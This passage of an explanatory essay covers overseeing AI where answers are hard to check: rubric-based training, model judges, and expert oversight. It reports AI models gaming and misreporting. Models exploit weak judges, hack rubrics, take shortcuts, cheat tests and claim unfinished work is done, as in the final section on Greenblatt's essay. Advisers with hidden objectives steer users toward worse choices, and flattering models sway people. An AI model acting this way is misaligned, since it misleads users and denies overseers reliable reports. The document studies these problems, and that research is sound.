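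Expertise may also help more when work can be clearly wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while completing the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and finished less as a result. The sample is too small for a precise estimate. Still, data scientists can recognise an invalid solution because they know the standard it fails to meet, but their knowledge gives them no such standard for choosing between two defensible options.

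### When graders think the advice comes from AI

People who oversee AI do not always defer to it. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports an experiment that Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded student work with the help of recommended grades. The recommendations were the same, but some experts believed they came from an algorithm and others believed they came from a human grader.

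When a recommendation was harsher than the expert would have been, experts raised the grade more if they thought the recommendation came from AI. According to Parker, the study's "equity gap" was 22% larger among experts who thought they were supervising AI. This is the opposite of the analysts' deference. The two tasks differ in many ways, but graders probably have firm opinions about what an essay deserves, whereas many of the analysts had not yet formed a view when they saw the agent's.

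If experts grade differently depending on whether a recommendation is labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague, their judging is flawed, but the difference alone doesn't establish which grade is wrong. The experts who thought they were correcting a machine may have rescued students from unfair grades, or those who thought they were reviewing a strict colleague may have been right to respect that colleague's judgment. Parker suggests hiding a recommendation's source until the supervisor has decided. That would remove the effect of the label, but it would also hide useful information if the AI system is known to be too harsh.

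### Advice about money, friends and morality

Experts rarely check the advice people get on personal decisions, so the person taking it is often the only overseer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for a decision before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some decisions were financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. The researchers had designed one option to be the best and three to be worse, including products that lock the buyer into a subscription and responses such as avoidance or self-blame.

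One AI adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden objective of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same objective along with established tactics for influencing people. The two advisers with the hidden objective multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. For someone with a 20% chance of preferring it, multiplying the odds by five would raise that chance to about 56%. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

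Most people still called the steered advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% said this of one steered adviser and 78.9% of the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. People rated the steered advisers no higher than the neutral one, but their ratings were a poor guide to which advisers were steered against their interests.

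A complaint was stronger evidence of steering in financial decisions than in emotional ones. On financial decisions, 13.2% of people declined to call the better-rated of the two steered advisers helpful, compared with 2.5% for the neutral one, so a complaint was about five times as likely when the advice was steered. On emotional decisions the figures were 13.5% and 12.8%, so a complaint was almost no evidence of steering. A developer who collected ratings from thousands of users might notice a problem with the shopping advice but could easily miss the same problem in advice about friendships. The standard for judging emotional advice was also easier to dispute. A tracker that doesn't exist is clearly a bad purchase, but calling avoidance a worse response to a quarrel relies on the researchers' view of how people should handle one.

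Cheng found that flattery can raise ratings. Cheng also asked some participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives. After talking to a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but more willing to use the model again. Some of them may well have been in the right. But if two friends each described their quarrel to the same flattering system, it could tell both of them that the other was to blame. Someone who saw both conversations could tell that the system was unreliable without deciding who was to blame, but each friend sees only their own.

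Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested the effect of moral advice in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They used the dilemma of whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, so the researchers showed some participants its argument in favour and others its argument against. The advice influenced participants' judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and participants underestimated its influence on them. If the dilemma has a right answer, one group received bad advice, but philosophers have argued about the question for decades, so the researchers could not score either group's judgments as right or wrong.

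## Training and grading models without an answer key

Like the researchers who tested ChatGPT's moral advice, developers who train a model to give advice often have no accepted answer to score it against. For maths and coding, they can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No program can check advice about a knee in this way. Developers have long used people's overall preferences for such work, and many now also use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

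### From a rubric to a reward

An expert, or increasingly another AI model, first writes criteria for one particular question. Criteria that a good answer should meet get positive weights, and faults it should avoid get negative ones. A model judge then reads an answer and decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of combining these verdicts into a reward:

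$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

A short rubric for the patient with the torn meniscus might produce these scores for one answer:

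| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends physiotherapy before surgery | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks how the tear arose | 3 | No | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of infection | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Promises that surgery will relieve the pain | −4 | No | 4 |

The answer earns 11 of 14 points, for a reward of 0.79. The rubric turns a fair amount of professional guidance into items that a judge can check just by reading. But an answer could get full marks and still state that the tear is causing the patient's pain, give an infection rate ten times too high, or fail to address her remark that she mainly wants to kneel in the garden. The rubric's author could add a criterion for each of these problems, but would have to think of them first.

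### Better scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. As a check, a panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, applied the same rubrics.

With the weak judge, rewards kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On the medical questions, all three panel members found that the model had failed to meet many of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met. The share of these criteria rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong judge, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for a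 claim that the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without the exact point.

A better judge may not be enough to solve this problem. The researchers also had the panel compare the model trained with the strong judge against the original model on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Model judges often favour long answers, but that bias can't easily explain why the panel preferred the original model's shorter ones.

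The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention, but not all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, each set-up had a single training run, and all the judges were models. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench are less one-sided, with 76.1% of the weight on including things.

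Researchers are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the reward during training so that a model can't raise its score with a simple template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness as typical exploits. It also gives judges known biases to study when a model starts to take advantage of them during training.

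Mahmoud's group also found a way to decide when to stop training without asking another judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. But the gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, thought the answers had become worse.

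### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer might hope to correct one model judge with another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on 5,003 items that people had already rated, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Three of the judges were ordinary language models, which reason before they answer, and two were "decision models", which only return a probability for each permitted verdict. The designs differ enough that one might expect the two kinds of judge to fail on different items.

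The language models and the decision models mostly failed on the same cases. On one decision model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight.

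An "error" here means a departure from the human ratings, which weren't always a reliable standard. The raters had instructions that the judges never saw, and most of the judges gave lower marks than the raters did, so some of the shared errors may come from judges reading a vague criterion in the same way. On learners' essays, a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.38 between judges, 0.18 between judges and the human labels, and 0.50 between human raters, so the raters evidently shared a standard that the judges missed. On single conversation turns, the judges matched the labels about as well as the raters matched one another (0.39 and 0.36), so it is hard to say who was wrong.

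Adding copies of the same judge helps even less, as the formula for correlated judges implies. The correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* came from juries of Qwen3 models, and juries of MiniMax models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, one copy of the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, three copies 47.5% and five copies 48.2%. Replacing that model with the next size up raised accuracy to 61.7%. The small gain from extra copies proves little on its own, because independent jurors who are right less than half the time would do worse as a group. The results across the juries are better evidence. Predictions from a formula that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those from a formula that included the correlation were off by less than 1.

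### How quickly a model learns to exploit its judge

A judge's errors matter more in training than in grading, because training reinforces whatever answers the judge wrongly accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how fast this happens. Wang trained two very small models to solve school maths problems, using a judge that saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. The reward depended on how confident the judge was that the final answer was correct. Wang had the reference answers and could count the correct solutions. The table shows results for the smaller model on problems it had not trained on.

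| Judge (parameters) | Accepted by the judge, start → step 150 | Actually correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Wang measured how many training steps it took for the judge to accept half of the wrong solutions it would have rejected at the start. With the two weakest judges this took about 19 steps, or only about 1,200 attempted solutions at 64 per step. With the 3-billion-parameter judge it took about 26 steps, and with the best judge three of the four runs ended before reaching that point. The accepted errors could be very ordinary. For example, the best judge accepted a solution in which the larger model correctly worked out that three children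 had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Some researchers expect the pace to depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the model's. In one comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that the judge's accuracy matters more than the gap between judge and model. Twelve model-judge pairings are too few to settle this.

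Wang also trained both models with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model improved by 5.4 percentage points, but no judge produced a detectable improvement. The smaller model didn't clearly improve with either kind of reward, so its failure to improve under the best judge may reflect its own limits. But it still ended at 32% when trained with correct answers, so the training method itself didn't cause its fall to 2% under the weakest judge.

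These models are tiny by current standards, and the speeds won't carry over to large ones. Approval rose while accuracy fell, as also happened when Google DeepMind's team trained a model without an opposing critic. A developer training a model to give advice would have data for the table's acceptance column but not for its correctness column.

### Learning from expert consensus

Another option is to teach a judge an agreed expert standard. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* how their company, Forum AI, did this for AI answers about the news. They also argue that AI developers need independent judges of this kind, which Forum AI builds, so the company has an interest in the result.

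Senior experts explained how they assessed real answers, and a small group turned their explanations into written rules. Other experts used the rules to label examples, and engineers adjusted a model judge until it reproduced those labels. Two experts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83 when sorting cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way it leaned, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. These figures are much higher than the 0.33 or so for conference reviewers, which again suggests that clear criteria help. On new examples, the judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for neutrality, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

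The paper also reports that judges built without expert guidance were much worse at spotting bad sources, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79. But these judges had only a minimal task description and none of the experts' labels, so the comparison mostly shows that a model can't infer a standard it wasn't given.

Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus isn't the same as truth and that another panel might have set different targets. When experts still disagreed after a larger group reviewed a case, the company settled the label by majority vote, so the label given to the judge didn't show that the case was disputed.

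### Asking specialists only what is wrong

Experts can sometimes help without knowing the answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions with *K* options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in her field. If she says no, she has ruled out one wrong option. An AI system with accuracy *A* always avoids that option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has *K* − 1 wrong options to choose from and avoids the ruled-out one with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). The share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out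 option is therefore

$$q = A + (1-A)\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Nobody has to identify a right answer, but each judgment carries less information. In this example, matching the precision of an ordinary answer key would take almost four times as many questions.

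On medical exam questions, the method gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key gave. However, the researchers simulated the specialists' judgments from known answers, so those judgments contained no mistakes. Real specialists' mistakes could change the estimate a lot when there are many options. With 16 options, mistakes that shifted *q* by one percentage point would shift the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

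The method could suit diagnosis, since a hip surgeon may be able to rule out the hip as the source of the patient's knee pain. It can't identify the right answer if it is missing from the list, a worry van Fraassen raised about explanations. It also has no obvious use for a claim like "the operation is worth it for you", because no specialist's field covers what the patient wants.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

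Even a reliable answer key checks only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how often leading models used shortcuts to reach correct answers in maths, physics and chemistry. These shortcuts included guessing a formula from a few cases, or recalling a likely compound and checking only that it fits the clues. The Alibaba team had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions, then built a shortcut detector from three AI judges.

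The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On the harder problems, 8.2% to 44.1% of a model's correct answers depended on a shortcut, and the share was generally higher for weaker models. When the researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, their reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

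Deciding whether a method is a shortcut partly means judging what the question was meant to test. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tried the primes nearby and found six that worked. The paper calls this a hack because the model skipped the intended number theory, but multiplying the six primes proves the answer is right. Guessing a formula is a better example of a hack, because the guess could fit the cases tried and still be wrong.

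Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as minimums, since the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. That claim seems too strong, because with those error rates the detector undercounts shortcuts only if they make up more than about 30% of solutions. Below that share, false alarms outnumber misses. The low rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

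How a model reaches an answer matters in training because a shortcut that works on one set of problems may fail on the next. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares models trained with limited or unreliable feedback, some of which improved on new problems and some of which did not. The models that did not improve often gave right answers with reasoning that didn't support them, and they received the same reward for a right answer as the models that improved.

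### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

Developers may not need to grade judgment at all if training on tasks they can grade also improves it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is optimistic that it does. In a February 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei*), the host suggested that models' need for verification shows they aren't general. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports Amodei's reply that models already generalise a great deal. It mostly agrees, but notes that they do less well outside the tasks they trained on. It adds that more work is checkable than people think, once one counts the checkable parts of larger tasks.

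Models' skill at writing seems to support this view, but Bowkis and colleagues count ordinary writing as easy to supervise and are more concerned about tasks that people judge badly. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing tests of AI honesty, hoping it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether another system is honest. To confirm that the skill had carried over, someone would have to tell good experiments from bad ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will also have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

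Transfer might still happen where nobody can confirm it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would partly address the difficulty of confirming it, using tasks that novices judge badly but experts judge well, and finished research whose results the model hasn't seen. Success on these would be evidence about harder tasks, but researchers would still have to assume that the harder tasks are similar.

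Direct tests so far show partial transfer between maths and open-ended conversation. For *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of California, Riverside trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. Rewarding correct maths answers raised the model's score on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversation with a reward model trained on human preferences raised it to 61.2%. Conversation training also improved maths almost as much as maths training did, with 79.2% correct on one benchmark compared with 79.8%.

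More variety in the checkable questions didn't close the gap. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a range of subjects, scored only 30.3% on conversation. This counts against the idea that developers only need to keep adding checkable tasks, though larger models might behave differently. Another AI model graded the conversations, so preference training may have done better partly because it teaches a model what judges like. Ordinary conversation is also fairly easy for people to judge, so even complete success there would be weak evidence about tasks that people misjudge.

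*ArgGYM* (2026) comes closer to judgment. It trains a model on arguments whose conclusions hold until an exception defeats them, in a form that a program can check. An everyday example is "The knee hurts and the scan shows a tear, so trim the tear," which the sham-surgery trial defeated. Training more than doubled the model's success on complete tasks of the same design, but its scores on two outside tests of reasoning with exceptions did not change. On one of those tests, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training. Its score on a set of related yes-or-no questions fell by two percentage points. In this single training run, the skill did not carry over even to tasks that look very similar.

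### Overselling work that is hard to check

In an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt described what these training problems may look like to users, based mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often left large tasks unfinished but reported them as complete, mentioned problems only in passing, and sometimes cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear. These problems occurred mostly on work that a program couldn't easily check. He thought AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing the work.

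Greenblatt found that asking a second copy of the model to review the work critically was only a partial safeguard. Reviewers did reasonably well on simple cases, but persuasive write-ups sometimes convinced them that a model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than runs that had accomplished more. When he directly asked a model whether it had followed all of his instructions, though, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so a direct question may catch a good deal of unfinished work.

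Greenblatt's best guess is that developers graded hard-to-check tasks in ways that rewarded models for appearing to succeed. That fits the experiments in which training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, but his essay can't establish the cause. He was pushing the models to their limits in long unsupervised runs, which he says probably made the problems more common than in ordinary use. He also often couldn't tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability, and other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. Still, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

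When a coding task is impossible, the developer knows it can't be done, which also makes the fault easier to fix. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

Developers may eventually be able to examine a model's internal activity for signs that it represents its work as incomplete. So far, researchers can interpret only part of that activity, and not reliably enough for oversight.
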